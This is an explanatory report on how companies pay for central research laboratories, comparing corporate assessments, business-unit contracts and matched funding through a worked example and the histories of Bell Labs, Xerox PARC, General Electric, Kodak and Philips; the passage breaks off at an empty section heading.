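# Central corporate funding versus business-unit contracts for industrial research laboratories

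## Who pays for a company's research laboratory

In an industrial research laboratory, a company's scientists and engineers look for new knowledge that the company may later turn into products, services or better ways of working. The laboratory earns little or nothing from outside customers, so the parts of the company that earn money have to fund it. Managers have argued for decades about how to collect that money and who should control it.

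Companies spend less on research than on development, the other part of "research and development" (R&D). The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, an international guide to measuring R&D, distinguishes three activities. Basic research is work to gain new knowledge with no particular application in view. Applied research is also work to gain new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses research and practical experience to create or improve products and processes. Companies spent $722 billion on R&D in the United States in 2023, of which 79% went to development, 15% to applied research and 6% to basic research, according to *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, a bulletin from NCSES, the federal centre for science statistics.

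### Business units and the central laboratory

Large companies usually divide themselves into business units, called divisions in older sources, each of which sells its own products and is responsible for its own profit. *Organization and Research and Development Decision Making Within the Decentralized Firm* (Rubenstein, 1962) identifies two features of such companies. The units largely run their own affairs, and headquarters controls them through performance measures, which it also uses to allocate rewards. The usual measure is annual profit. Headquarters cannot follow every decision about prices, staff and suppliers, but annual profit combines the effects of those decisions in one figure that accountants already produce and that allows some comparison between units.

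The measure is poorly suited to research because a dollar spent on research lowers this year's profit, while the return may be a decade or more away. Arora, Belenzon and Rios (2011), in *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations*, point out that unit managers are rewarded mainly for the results of their own units. Managers may also have moved to another job before a project produces a return. Kobe and Völker (2001), in *Organisation und Finanzierung der Forschung bei Konzernen*, a German study of research at 13 corporations, add that nobody can judge distant results with much confidence. A manager can therefore hide neglect of the distant future fairly easily, whereas a bad year is much harder to hide.

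A central laboratory is a research organization that serves the whole company and reports to headquarters, not to one business unit. The economic case for having one starts from technologies that more than one unit can use. Kobe and Völker set it out with two units, whose future business is worth W₁ and W₂. Technology 1 helps only the first unit, technology 2 helps only the second, and technology 3 helps both. Write T for the level the company reaches in each technology and A for what it spends to get there. A fully informed planner would choose the levels that maximise

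W₁(T₁, T₃) + W₂(T₂, T₃) − A₁ − A₂ − A₃.

The manager of the first unit is spending that unit's own money, so they have reason to look only at W₁. They stop investing in technology 3 once another dollar no longer pays for itself in the first unit, however much it would have added to W₂. The gain to the second unit is a spillover, a benefit of research that goes to someone other than the unit that paid for it.

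The two managers could split the cost, but they have to bargain over it, and each has a reason to understate how much the technology is worth to them. At the Swiss company Roche, biosensors mattered to both the pharmaceuticals and the diagnostics divisions. Kobe and Völker report that work on them took a long time to begin because the divisions could not agree on what money and staff each would contribute.

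The main argument for business-unit funding is that people in a business unit know what their customers want, while a laboratory that answers to headquarters may not. Arora and colleagues also raise the possibility of "capture", in which researchers at a central laboratory choose projects because the science interests them, with too little regard for what the company could earn.

### Three ways to pay

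Rubenstein long ago asked companies whether they "taxed" their divisions to support a central laboratory or had the laboratory charge for its services.

A **corporate assessment** is a compulsory charge on business units or subsidiaries, usually a share of revenue, which headquarters spends on research. Anderson and Butler (2009), in *Industrial R&D in transition*, drew on interviews with more than 130 people at 15 American companies and found that many central laboratories were funded by such a charge after the Second World War. Research executives collected the money and were free to set the laboratory's goals. Bell Labs, the laboratory of the telephone company AT&T, is the most famous case.

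Under a **business-unit contract**, a business unit chooses a research project and pays for it from its own budget. The laboratory becomes a supplier, and the unit can spend its money elsewhere or keep it. General Electric largely adopted this arrangement in 1986. Its weakness is a lack of continuity, because a company cannot hire and dismiss specialists each time demand changes. Kobe and Völker therefore advise companies to set rough budgets two or three years ahead and to make the contracts equally long.

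Under **matched funding**, the company adds a fixed amount of central money for every dollar a business unit puts into a project. At one for one, a unit that wants $2 million of research pays $1 million. If the unit cancels the project, the laboratory loses the matching central money too. If the company instead splits the laboratory's budget between central and unit money, a cancellation need not reduce the central part. Siemens, for instance, paid for its central research with 40% from an assessment, 40% from unit contracts and 20% from outside, mostly public, sources.

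| Arrangement | Who decides the topic | Who bears the cost | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate assessment | Headquarters or the head of the laboratory | Every unit, usually in proportion to revenue | Headquarters |
| Business-unit contract | The unit that buys | The unit that buys | The unit that buys, at the latest when the contract runs out |
| Matched funding | The unit, within rules that headquarters sets | The unit and headquarters, at a fixed ratio | Either of them |

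In practice, companies mix these funding methods. Eleven of the 13 corporations in Kobe and Völker's study had central research, and none of the eleven relied on a single source of funding. At Bosch, the German engineering company, the assessment supplied 70% of the central research budget. It worked partly like a price, because only 20 of those 70 percentage points were based on each unit's revenue, while the other 50 were based on how much of the laboratory's work the unit had taken up in the past.

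### A company with three units

A hypothetical company has three business units, A, B and C, with revenues of $500 million, $300 million and $200 million. Its central laboratory costs $20 million a year. Total revenue is $1 billion, so an assessment of 2% of each unit's revenue covers the cost. A pays $10 million, B pays $6 million and C pays $4 million.

Unit managers compare the 2% assessment with their profit. If each unit earns 10% of its revenue before the assessment, it loses a fifth of that profit. C, for example, makes $20 million and pays $4 million.

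Suppose headquarters now abolishes the assessment and tells the laboratory to sell its work. A and B sign contracts for what they paid before, but C's manager declines. C reports a profit of $20 million instead of $16 million, a rise of 25% with no change in its business. The laboratory has $16 million and must cut a fifth of its work, unless A and B agree to make up the difference by raising their payments to 2.5% of revenue each.

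| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Laboratory receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $500m | $300m | $200m | |
| 2% assessment | $10m | $6m | $4m | $20m |
| Contracts, C declines, laboratory shrinks | $10m | $6m | $0 | $16m |
| Contracts, C declines, A and B fill the gap | $12.5m | $7.5m | $0 | $20m |

The effect depends a good deal on which unit declines. If A declined instead, the laboratory would lose half its income, and B and C would need to pay 4% of their revenue to make up the loss.

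The 2% rate gives round numbers but is on the high side. The corporations that Kobe and Völker studied spent 5% to 20% of revenue on R&D, and 5% to 8% of that R&D spending went to central research that no business unit had ordered. Even the highest combination comes to 1.6% of revenue.

The totals don't show how each funding method affects single projects. Suppose a project costs $3 million and would be worth $2 million to each of the three units. The company would gain $6 million for $3 million, but no unit would buy the project alone, because it would pay $3 million for a $2 million benefit. Under the assessment, headquarters can order the work and charge the units $1.5 million, $0.9 million and $0.6 million, so each pays less than it gains. With one-for-one matching, a single unit would pay $1.5 million and have a reason to buy the project, provided headquarters has already set the matching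 money aside.

Contracts look better with different figures. No business unit will pay for a project that costs $3 million and is worth $1 million to the whole company, but a laboratory director with assessment money might well fund it, either from misjudging its value or from liking the science. These examples can't show whether companies more often pass up worthwhile projects or fund wasteful ones.

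### Money, authority and location

Discussions of "centralized" research conflate three things: the source of the money (whose accounts it comes from), budget authority (who decides what it is spent on), and location (where the researchers work).

A corporate assessment separates funding from control, since the units supply the money and headquarters spends it. The units can still influence how central research money is spent. Hoechst, a German chemical company, financed nearly all its central research by assessment but allocated about half of that money in consultation with the units. At ABB, a Swiss-Swedish engineering group, the committee that steered central research consisted mainly of the heads of the business units. A laboratory's location doesn't determine who funds or controls it. BASF did its research in central laboratories and paid for 85% of it through contracts.

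Kobe and Völker remark that research paid for out of the whole group's profits could also be seen as funded by an assessment on the business units, because the units earned those profits. In their view, the practical difference is that a unit paying an assessment can see what the money is for, and may have more influence over its use.

Many studies observe only one of three things (who funds the research, who controls it and where it is done) and infer the rest. In *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation*, Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019) used survey answers from 96 large companies about the share of the R&D budget that headquarters provided. They call this share "budget authority", so they use the source of money as a measure of the power to decide. They do not infer location from it, noting that headquarters can control research without gathering the researchers in one place.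 Arora and colleagues had no data on budgets and instead looked at whether a company had a corporate laboratory and whether it assigned its patents to headquarters or to the unit that made the invention (18.9% of some 595,000 patents went to units).

Eklund (2018), in *The Knowledge-Incentive Trade-off*, inferred the structure of 49 drug companies from the job titles in their top management teams and checked the result in interviews, but warns that indirect measures may fit a company's real structure poorly. The labels can also confuse specialists. Eklund groups Argyres and Silverman's (2004) *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge* with studies that compare staff numbers in corporate and divisional laboratories. Argyres and colleagues, including Silverman, later cite the same study as a precedent for measuring control of the budget.

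Another gap is that earlier work on how companies organize R&D dealt almost entirely with research, although development takes most of the money, as Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022) observe in *The Organizational Structure of Development and Firm Innovation*.

This limits what a manager can learn from a finding that centralized companies invent different things from decentralized ones. The cause might be who pays for the research, who makes the decisions or where the researchers work, and a company can change one of these without changing the others.

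### The claim

The claim to be tested is that business-unit money raises adoption and narrows horizons.

Adoption here means the use of a research result in the company's products, services or working processes. Publications and patents do not count. The reasoning about adoption is that a manager who has chosen and paid for a project wants the result and has probably made room for it in the unit's plans. A project's horizon is how far ahead its expected payoff lies, and the reasoning about horizons is based on the yearly profit statement.

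Horizon is different from breadth, the range of technical fields that a project draws on or affects. Kobe and Völker point out that work for several units can be short-term. A coating that all three units in the example could use next year would be broad but short-term, while a 12-year search for one drug would be narrow but long-term. Business-unit funding might discourage both projects, the coating because most of its benefit would go to other units and the drug because it would pay off too late for the manager funding it.

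*Trends in Industrial R&D Management and Organization* (Bean, 2002) describes a survey of 209 very large firms in the United States, Japan and Europe. Firms that spent more of their R&D budget on short-term work did better at getting products to market on time. This is evidence about how firms spent the money, not about which part of the company provided it, since central money can also fund short-term work.

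## Funding by corporate assessment: Bell Labs and early Xerox PARC

The Bell System was the group of companies through which AT&T provided most American telephone service until 1984. It paid for research through "license contracts" between AT&T and the local telephone companies. Despite the name, these contracts were a corporate assessment on the local companies' revenue. AT&T controlled most of the companies that paid, holding a majority of the shares in 21 of the 23 in 1964, according to a handbook Western Electric (1964) published for its new managers. AT&T also owned 99.82% of Western Electric, which manufactured the Bell System's equipment.

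### What the local companies paid and received

The arrangement grew out of the telephone patents. According to Western Electric, about 300 local companies held licenses to use Bell telephones in 1881, many of them for a single city, and none knew how the others had solved the same problems. They rented their telephones from the parent company and had a right to use its existing and future inventions. AT&T introduced a percentage charge in 1902, according to *Toward an Analysis of Telephone License Contracts and Measured Rates* (Buckalew, Czamanski and McDermott, 1979), a report for Maryland's telephone regulator. The first contract with terms like the later ones dates from 1918, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979).

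A local company's fee paid for the use of AT&T's patents and research results, and for advice on engineering, finance, accounting, law and the handling of calls. Until 1927 the fee also covered the rent on the company's telephones. Buckalew and colleagues give the full history of the rate.

| Period | Charge to each local company | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1902–1925 | 4.5% of gross revenue | Fee includes rent of telephones |
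| 1926 | 4% | AT&T gives up its surplus on the fee |
| 1927 | 2% | AT&T sells the telephones to the local companies |
| 1928–1947 | 1.5% | Lower rate |
| 1948–September 1974 | 1% | Lower rate |
| From October 1974 | A share of AT&T's actual costs, up to 2.5% of revenue | Billing by cost |

The 4.5% and 1.5% rates also appear in *Michigan Bell Telephone Co. v. Odell* (1930), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

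In 1925 AT&T collected $30.2 million from its 4.5% fee on local revenues, which implies revenues of about $671 million, and spent $26.5 million on the services. Regulators and the public objected to the surplus, and in 1926 AT&T cut the fee to 4%. At that rate, the 1925 fee would have brought in $26.8 million, $0.3 million more than the services cost.

The later cuts in the fee were not cuts in research. The fee halved in 1927 because AT&T stopped charging rent for telephones. A fixed percentage of a growing business also yields a growing sum. At a constant rate of 1%, Pacific Telephone, the Bell company in California, paid $12.2 million in 1965 and $24.7 million in 1973, and AT&T never had to ask Pacific's managers for the extra money.

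In October 1974 AT&T began to bill the local companies for its costs instead. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, AT&T started with the actual cost of the services and added a return on the capital it used to supply them, at the rate the Bell System's telephone business had earned the year before. It then subtracted its patent royalties, added federal income tax on the return, and divided the total among the local companies. Pacific's payment rose 57% in 1975, from $29.6 million to $46.7 million. Little of this increase came from growth in research, because Pacific's share of Bell Labs' costs rose by only $2.3 million that year. Most of it must have come from the new way of billing or from AT&T's other services.

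The fee always covered more than research. The commission's staff estimated that about 40% of the contract's costs originated at Bell Labs. In 1977 the local companies together paid a fee of about 1.7% of their revenue, so the laboratory's share was roughly 0.7% of revenue.

### How the charge reached the telephone bill

State commissions set the price of local telephone service. A commission multiplied the value of the company's property by a fair rate of return, then added operating expenses to get the revenue that subscribers had to provide. The license fee counted as an operating expense.

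In the Michigan case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District accepted a property value of $150.5 million and a fair return of 7%, or $10.5 million a year. With expenses of $31.4 million, the company needed about $42 million. The state's rates gave it $38.9 million, and the court struck them down. A 1.5% fee on those revenues is about $580,000. If the court had refused to count the fee, the company could have claimed that much less from its subscribers.

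In an ordinary company, a corporate assessment comes out of the business units' profits, but Bell's local telephone companies recovered theirs from subscribers as long as regulators accepted the fee. Their managers therefore had little reason to fight the charge, which probably accounts for much of its stability.

If a regulator rejected part of the fee, the local company still owed AT&T the full amount. The California Public Utilities Commission had no power to stop the payment or rewrite the contract. It could only exclude the rejected part from telephone rates, which left shareholders to bear the cost. AT&T owned about 90% of Pacific's shares, so the commission saw no basis for treating the contract as a bargain between independent parties.

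Some commissions rejected part of the fee. Buckalew and colleagues report that regulators in Kentucky and Massachusetts continued to allow only 1% when the fee rose after 1974. A similar dispute in Kansas reached the courts, where Judge Abbott wrote the opinion.

### Two payers for one laboratory

Bell Telephone Laboratories became a separate company on January 1, 1925, owned equally by AT&T and Western Electric. AT&T authorized and paid for research and for systems engineering, the work of matching new knowledge to the needs of the telephone network. It recovered these costs through the license contracts. Western Electric authorized and paid for the development and design of the equipment it would make.

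| Work at Bell Labs | Share of technical staff, 1964 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Research | about 12% | AT&T, through the license fee |
| Systems engineering | about 17% | AT&T, through the license fee |
| Development | about 70% | Western Electric, including government work |

The staff figures come from Western Electric. Noll (2015), in *Memories, A Personal History of Bell Telephone Laboratories*, puts the research area at only 10% of Bell Labs. Staff numbers are an imperfect guide to funding, because AT&T also paid for "fundamental development" (early work on new kinds of device). Some of the people who did this work were in the same departments as those on Western Electric's projects.

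Most of Bell Labs ran on something close to a business-unit contract, despite its reputation as the model of central funding. The corporate assessment paid for the rest. About seven in ten of its technical staff worked in development, and most of that work was for the manufacturer Western Electric, which decided which designs it wanted, paid for them and expected to be able to build them economically. Slightly less than a third of the development staff worked in branch laboratories at Western Electric's factories.

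The boundary between the two was partly a matter of bookkeeping. Bell Labs organized its work into numbered projects called cases, and the staff of the California Public Utilities Commission counted 85 on AT&T's account and about 200 on Western Electric's. Some came in pairs. For example, AT&T paid for "Fundamental Development of Magnetic Devices" and Western Electric paid for "Development and Design of Magnetic Devices", and people from the same departments worked on both. In the staff's view, Western Electric took over the funding once researchers had shown that a device was feasible. Researchers with a promising result didn't have to find a customer, because Western Electric was already paying for the next stage.

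### The regulators' objection

The local companies paid AT&T's fee and bought much of their equipment from AT&T's manufacturer. Regulators suspected that AT&T was overcharging these captive subsidiaries for both, knowing that subscribers would ultimately pay.

The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Smith v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1930). The Illinois commission had ordered lower telephone rates in Chicago, and Illinois Bell had persuaded a lower court to block the order. The commission argued that Western Electric's prices were excessive. The lower court had judged those prices by Western Electric's profit on all its business and by the higher prices that other manufacturers charged. The Supreme Court rejected this method and required findings on Western Electric's earnings from its sales to Bell companies in particular. It also required the lower court to establish what the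 services covered by the fee had cost AT&T, and how much of that cost belonged to Illinois Bell's business within Illinois. The Supreme Court did not find that AT&T had overcharged anyone.

Six days earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan had been easier on AT&T. It accepted a finding that the fee did not exceed the value of the services and refused to take Western Electric's profits into account. The value of research can differ greatly from its cost. If AT&T spends $1 million on work worth $3 million to the local companies, it can charge $3 million under a value test but only $1 million under a cost test. Neither test requires anyone to show that the local companies would have bought the work by choice.

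Federal investigators took up the complaint later in the decade. A proposed report in 1938 recommended direct regulation of Western Electric's prices and competitive bidding for all purchases, according to the website History of Computer Communications. The investigators had not let AT&T call or cross-examine witnesses, and the company publicly rebutted the report point by point. The California Public Utilities Commission (1949) recorded Pacific's arguments that the state had no power to interfere with the license contract and that AT&T did not dominate Pacific's affairs.

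By the 1970s critics had begun to complain that some of Western Electric's prices were too low. Other manufacturers were now competing with it to sell equipment such as office switchboards. They had to recover their research costs from their customers, whereas a fee paid by every telephone subscriber covered part of Western Electric's. Two parties speaking for the competitors told the California Public Utilities Commission about a Bell Labs project that, they said, dealt exclusively with business equipment, mainly a switchboard called Dimension. AT&T had authorized almost $7 million for the project in 1975 and 1976 and charged all of it to the license contracts.

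The commission's staff had a broader objection. Two accountants spent two years on the license contract, and one, Lloyd Humphrey, went through the Bell Labs cases individually. AT&T had paid $218 million for research and fundamental development in the year to April 1976. Humphrey classed $153.9 million of this, or 71%, as work related to products, which he thought Western Electric should fund. He included nearly all basic and applied research, partly because such research had previously led to products such as the laser and the transistor. He also objected that the local companies paid for the work but did not have final approval of the budget.

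AT&T's witnesses defended the arrangement. Kenneth McKay of Bell Labs said that the first transistor had been a laboratory experiment of no commercial use at the time, so it was wrong to call the work product development. Morris Tanenbaum of AT&T argued that Western Electric could not be expected to fund research of such scope and that no local company was likely to afford it alone, so much of it would stop. He added that telephone companies needed applied research to choose among the technologies manufacturers offered. McKay pointed out that Bell Labs' quality assurance staff, whose work the license fee covered, could stop Western Electric from shipping equipment that failed to meet their standards.

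The commission accepted neither side's test. Humphrey's reasoning would make almost any successful research the manufacturer's expense, because somebody eventually makes something with it, while AT&T's would count almost any spending as benefiting the telephone companies in some way. The commission instead asked whether an expense was of "direct and primary benefit" to the people who paid telephone bills. Work whose main purpose was a product to sell against competitors failed this test, even if the network also gained from it.

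### How Xerox paid for PARC

No public commission examined Xerox's internal charges, so outsiders know the finances of its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) only in outline. Xerox opened PARC in 1970 as a corporate laboratory, proposed by its chief scientist, Jack Goldman, and run by the physicist George Pake. PARC's money came from the corporate research budget, which depended on copier profits and which Goldman defended at headquarters. No product unit ordered PARC's work or could cancel it. By Kobe and Völker's reasoning, this amounted to an assessment, whether or not the accounts showed it as one.

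PARC's managers used their freedom mainly to hire. Robert Taylor, who had directed the Pentagon's main computing research programme, recruited computer scientists before Xerox had a product for them to work on.

Headquarters still had final approval over large purchases. In 1969 Xerox had bought a computer manufacturer, Scientific Data Systems. When PARC's computer scientists wanted a machine from a rival, Digital Equipment Corporation, headquarters refused, so the researchers built a compatible computer themselves. The computer unit had no formal say in PARC's budget, but headquarters considered the unit's interests. A laboratory funded by contracts from that unit would presumably have found it harder to work around the refusal.

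PARC was in California, far from headquarters in Connecticut and the copier business centred on Rochester, New York, but the organizational distance probably mattered more. No product unit had reserved engineers or factory space for what PARC might deliver, and PARC had no equivalent of Bell Labs' Western Electric. In the mid-1970s, when much of the research already existed, Xerox in effect created a customer for it by setting up a Systems Development Division to turn it into office products.

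### Patience, shared benefits and hiring

The best argument for an assessment is that some research takes longer than any business unit would wait. In the late 1930s, radio researchers at Bell began building experimental microwave devices and measuring how the signals travelled. McKay told the California Public Utilities Commission that some of their instruments were used in radar work in the early 1940s and then in developing the transcontinental microwave relay system. Bell Labs was still publishing new findings in the 1970s, by then on how rain affects higher frequencies. A manager with a yearly profit target is unlikely to have signed a contract for this work in 1938, when nobody could have described what the company would receive.

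Mowery (1995), in *The Boundaries of the U.S. Firm in R&D*, explains why contracts with outside laboratories work badly for such research. When the outcome is highly uncertain, the parties cannot write down what should happen in every case. Either side may have invested in staff or equipment that it can't easily use elsewhere, and the other can exploit this by threatening to leave. Independent laboratories in the United States mostly sold simple services such as materials analysis, and their share of the scientists in industrial research fell from 15.2% in 1921 to 6.9% in 1946. Inside one company, headquarters can settle disputes, so the threat to leave carries less weight. But the research is just as uncertain, so a contract between a business unit and the company's own laboratory will have the same gaps.

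An assessment also spreads the cost of research that many units can use. Pacific paid about 9.4% of what Bell Labs billed AT&T. In the year to April 1976, it paid about $20 million and had access to the results of a $218 million programme, most of which it would never have bought alone.

The third advantage is recruitment. Interviewees told Anderson and Butler that research posts at Bell Labs, General Electric and IBM had once offered the prestige and autonomy of a university appointment without the teaching. In the discussion printed with William Brinkman's *Research Restructuring and Assessment at AT&T*, a workshop participant recalled that one of the big arguments for research unconnected to the business was the hope that some of the people it attracted would later turn to practical work. Brinkman, speaking for AT&T's research organization, was not convinced that a more applied laboratory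 would recruit worse people. Some of his best recruits were engineers who had already spent a few years in industry.

All three advantages depend on continued funding. According to the National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006), the "tax" on the local companies' revenues more than covered wide-ranging research for almost six decades, and Noll also considers stable funding critical to Bell Labs' success. But AT&T collected the money from regulated monopolies, and patents protected Xerox's copier business from most competition until the 1970s. Their laboratories may have owed their security to those profits as much as to the assessment. Units with thin margins and strong competitors have far more reason to oppose the assessment.

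Buckalew and colleagues pointed out that present telephone subscribers bore the cost of the fee, while most research benefits future subscribers.

### Paying without a say

The weakness of an assessment is that unit managers have to pay it regardless, so they gain little by asking what the laboratory is doing and have no reason to set aside the engineers, factory time and money needed to use a result. The researchers can also keep their budget without ever visiting the units.

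General Electric charged its units for research from 1946, but Anderson and Butler found that the laboratory's output was often irrelevant to those units. A Bell Labs manager told them that the lab's research had had a "relatively minor" effect on AT&T's business. Brinkman thought the research had become "more academic than it should have been" by the time of the 1984 breakup. These judgments deserve some caution because they date from after the laboratories had changed course, and managers who carried out the change had reason to believe it was necessary.

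In the Bell System, regulators ended up asking the questions a paying customer would have asked. Buckalew and colleagues drafted questions for the Maryland commission to ask the local company about what Bell Labs had recently developed to help local service, how soon the company would install it, and whether the residential customers paying for research got any immediate benefit. The company had testified that the value of the services far exceeded their price, but Buckalew and colleagues found no cost data to support the charge.

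AT&T's systems engineers were a partial remedy. They stayed in close contact with both the researchers and the telephone companies' engineers, and they outlined a development's purpose and economic value before the development engineers took it on. Western Electric maintained that the local companies had "a great deal of influence" over the Bell System's course. That is weaker than the final approval Humphrey found missing, but the assessment at least paid for people whose job was to find out what the local companies needed, and Western Electric then paid to develop the equipment. PARC had central funding in its first years but neither arrangement, and their absence may have contributed as much as central funding did to its distance from the product units.

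## Funding by business-unit contract: General Electric, Kodak and Philips

Under a business-unit contract, the manager who pays for the research also chooses it. The clearest statement of this idea is Lord Rothschild's 1971 report to the British government on how ministers should manage the research they paid for. Rothschild had co-ordinated research at the oil company Shell before he took charge of the government's policy unit.

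### The customer and the contractor

Under Rothschild's rule, the customer chooses the research and pays for it, and the contractor carries it out "if he can". The Spectator (1971) explained that the rule covered only applied research and development.

Research councils, the public bodies that fund science, had controlled much of the money for applied work. Rothschild wanted to move it to government departments, which would commission research from the councils or from anyone else. Parker (2016), in *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D*, writes that each department would have a Chief Scientist to act as customer on its behalf. Parker adds that Rothschild thought departments would come to understand the results of research they managed. Companies later made much the same argument about the adoption of research.

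Many scientists opposed the plan, arguing that creative research needs freedom and that applied science grows out of basic research chosen from curiosity. A customer can't use a contract to order a discovery nobody has made, or to get help with a need it hasn't yet noticed. The Spectator found the evidence for the scientists' two claims poor. It thought the row had mainly exposed how little anyone knew about creativity and freedom, and that a new book by Freddy Jevons and colleagues at Manchester University had undermined some common beliefs about the benefits of basic research. But it also thought discovery was much harder to predict and manage than many people liked to believe.

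Rothschild's report specified what percentage of each research council's work should be put under contract. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *government research and development*, one speaker liked the principle but doubted that anyone could fix such figures precisely. The government adopted the system, but in medicine it lasted only until 1981, when the Medical Research Council got its money back, against the general direction of science policy (Davies, 2018, *Rothschild reversed*).

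Companies had to choose a percentage too, and some of them set it very high.

### General Electric gives the units a choice

General Electric's central laboratory had relied on an assessment since 1946. The assessment supplied 75–80% of its research money, according to Anderson and Butler's full interview report, *History of Physicists in Industry* (2008). The laboratory's director and his staff decided how to spend it. They put most of it into fields that roughly matched the company's businesses, and small amounts into business problems that needed attention and exploratory work unrelated to any existing business.

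Jack Welch became chief executive of General Electric in 1981 and set out to make the company more competitive. By 1986, when Walter Robb took over the laboratory, many unit managers were asking why the company needed one. They complained that the laboratory did nothing for them and that the assessment cut their profits.

Robb feared that the business units would persuade headquarters to close the laboratory, so he gave them control over most of its money. Headquarters still paid about 25% of the budget, for overhead such as upkeep. Researchers had to get all their project funding from the units. Each unit had to contribute something, but it could choose what its money funded. *80 years of research at the Philips Natuurkundig Lab* (De Vries, 2005) says the laboratory had to win three-quarters of its budget by contract from 1987, so Robb's decision probably took a year to take effect.

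The change affected authority more than the source of the money. The units had supplied 75–80% of the research money through the assessment, and after the change they supplied about 75% of the budget through contracts. General Electric was highly profitable at the time, and Anderson and Butler found no cut to research.

Because units had to contribute, this arrangement was less harsh on the laboratory than an open market. In the earlier example of a company with three units, C's manager declined to buy any research and kept $4 million. At General Electric, C would have had to spend something at the laboratory, and its manager could have argued only about how much and on what.

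Researchers now had to persuade managers lower down in the company, who had smaller budgets and more immediate goals. One researcher told Anderson and Butler that preparing and presenting plans took up more of the working day. Researchers learned to look for each business's "critical path", the steps on which its plans depended, because managers had money for work on it. Another researcher, who had joined in the 1960s, recalled that their first manager spent thirty years at the laboratory and never visited a business unit, but by 2003 people were visiting twice a week.

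Jeffrey Immelt, who succeeded Welch in 2001, thought the laboratory was doing too much short-term work. A research manager estimated in 2003 that 50–60% of its money came from the business units and the rest from headquarters or the government. Headquarters paid for a new group of longer-range "Advanced Technology" projects, but some researchers still got all their money from the units. The change also had a drawback, as one researcher admitted to knowing the business less well than before.

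Immelt also took back some authority from the unit heads, who had controlled the choice of research under Welch but now mostly gave advice. Scott Donnelly, who ran the laboratory, invited them every quarter to a one-day strategy meeting with its leading specialists.

### Kodak moves the researchers too

Kodak went further than General Electric by giving its business units the researchers as well as the money. In 1982 Kodak still funded its research laboratories centrally and let them decide how to spend most of the budget. A manager who arrived around then found "absolutely no linkage" between the researchers and the people who turned inventions into products. In 1986 Kodak reorganized into business units and assigned some of the central laboratory's groups to them. By 1992 all research reported directly to the units.

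When Anderson and Butler visited Kodak in 2003, headquarters paid for 10% of the research. The business units paid for the rest, which was done in laboratories they had set up inside the old research centre. Even centrally funded researchers felt pressure to make their work relevant to a unit. Many doubted that Kodak still did research at all and thought no newcomer would join the company for its research programme.

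This is weak evidence about contracts themselves, because within about six years Kodak changed who paid for research, who chose it and whom the researchers worked for, and the interviews can't separate the effects of these changes. One Kodak physicist attributed the change to another cause, the loss of the company's near-monopoly.

### Philips: from 1% of sales to two-thirds by contract

The Dutch electronics company Philips had a central laboratory in Eindhoven, the Natuurkundig Laboratorium ("physics laboratory"), and smaller research laboratories abroad. The board of management set the laboratories' total budget, about 1.1% of sales in the late 1970s, and the business units funded it by contributing a percentage of their turnover, according to Europhysics News (1979).

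Philips considered contracts ten years before it introduced them. In 1979 a committee of research managers and a senior colleague from product development compared four options:

- Leave the funding as it was.
- Let the units sign agreements about the research, with the board still paying.
- Make the units pay for what they signed.
- Hand part of the research over to the units.

The committee thought that an agreement would carry more weight if money came with it, and recommended the third option. A. E. Pannenborg, who represented research on the board, had already said that the funding should stay as it was. The company's managers rejected the proposal at a meeting that October.

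One practical difficulty was that a business unit might not have enough development staff to take on the research done for it. The committee judged about 40% of Philips's research to be applied and suitable for contracts. Half of this was for a single unit, Elcoma, which made electronic components, but Elcoma's development staff could take on only half of that work. By the committee's figures, about a tenth of all Philips research was therefore applied work that Elcoma could not take on.

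Pannenborg sketched the effectiveness of research against the strength of its link with development, and expected a bell-shaped curve. Colleagues came to call it the Pannenborg curve. If the link is too weak, the laboratory becomes isolated from the company's practical needs, and if it is too strong, the laboratory duplicates the work of the development departments and loses its reason to exist. Pannenborg had no measurements to support the curve, but it explains why Philips managers argued more about the share of contracts than about the principle.

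In 1989 S. van Houten, Pannenborg's successor on the board, announced that the laboratories would have to get about two-thirds of their budget from contracts with the business units. The board would allocate 0.3% of turnover directly, down from about 1%, to protect long-term, risky research. One manager later recalled the silence after his colleagues heard the news. Other large companies had already made the change, so the researchers had little basis for arguing that Philips should be an exception.

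Some accounts give the date as 1990, which was the first year of research under the new system. The share paid by contract then held steady. Europhysics News' *Long-Term University Partnerships Sought* (1993) reported that research cost about 1% of sales and that five business units paid for two-thirds of it by contract. The Dutch magazine Computable gave the same split some years later, in a report on job cuts due by 2003, when the budget was €340 million.

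The two-thirds share was well above the 40% that the committee had thought suitable for contracts. Philips had tied its research more closely to the units in the intervening decade, so the suitable share had probably grown. The first negotiations left the laboratories' programme for 1990 largely unchanged. Research managers said this was natural after years of listening to the units.

The negotiations had much more effect on the size of the budget. In February 1988, before the contracts, every unit except Lighting already said it wanted to pay less for research. In April 1990 the laboratories had to produce a plan to save 120 million guilders over three years, more than the board had asked for, and to reduce their staff from about 4,300 to about 3,000. The plan closed laboratories in Brussels and Sunnyvale. Contracts were only part of the cause, because Philips was in serious trouble and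 soon afterwards ordered every part of the company to cut 15% of its staff. But de Vries describes a problem specific to contracts. Units cut their research spending when profits are poor, and the laboratory's managers thought those units most needed new products.

Philips's history also gives some support to the scientists' reply to Rothschild. Two of the laboratory's great successes were the Plumbicon, a tube for television cameras, and LOCOS, a technique for making computer chips. De Vries traces both mainly to the laboratory's own initiative, without a request from any unit, in the years of central funding. But in those years the units left much of the laboratory's other work unused, so the two successes don't show that central funding was worthwhile overall.

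According to van Gerven's *Let's not mourn the demise of the Natlab* (2023), many former employees date the laboratory's downfall to the introduction of contracts in 1989. But van Gerven thinks the laboratory could not have survived in any case.

Philips kept its research together in one organization, and patents helped research managers defend this arrangement. The laboratories used about 14% of the R&D budget and produced 40% of the company's patents. Philips could exchange rights to these patents for rights to other companies' inventions, a benefit that a business unit buying a single project would probably give little weight. In 1993 research managers showed the board a calculation that the patents more than covered the annual research budget. The managers had an obvious interest in that result, and the calculation relied partly on an estimate of what the exchanged rights were worth.

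### From proposal to handover

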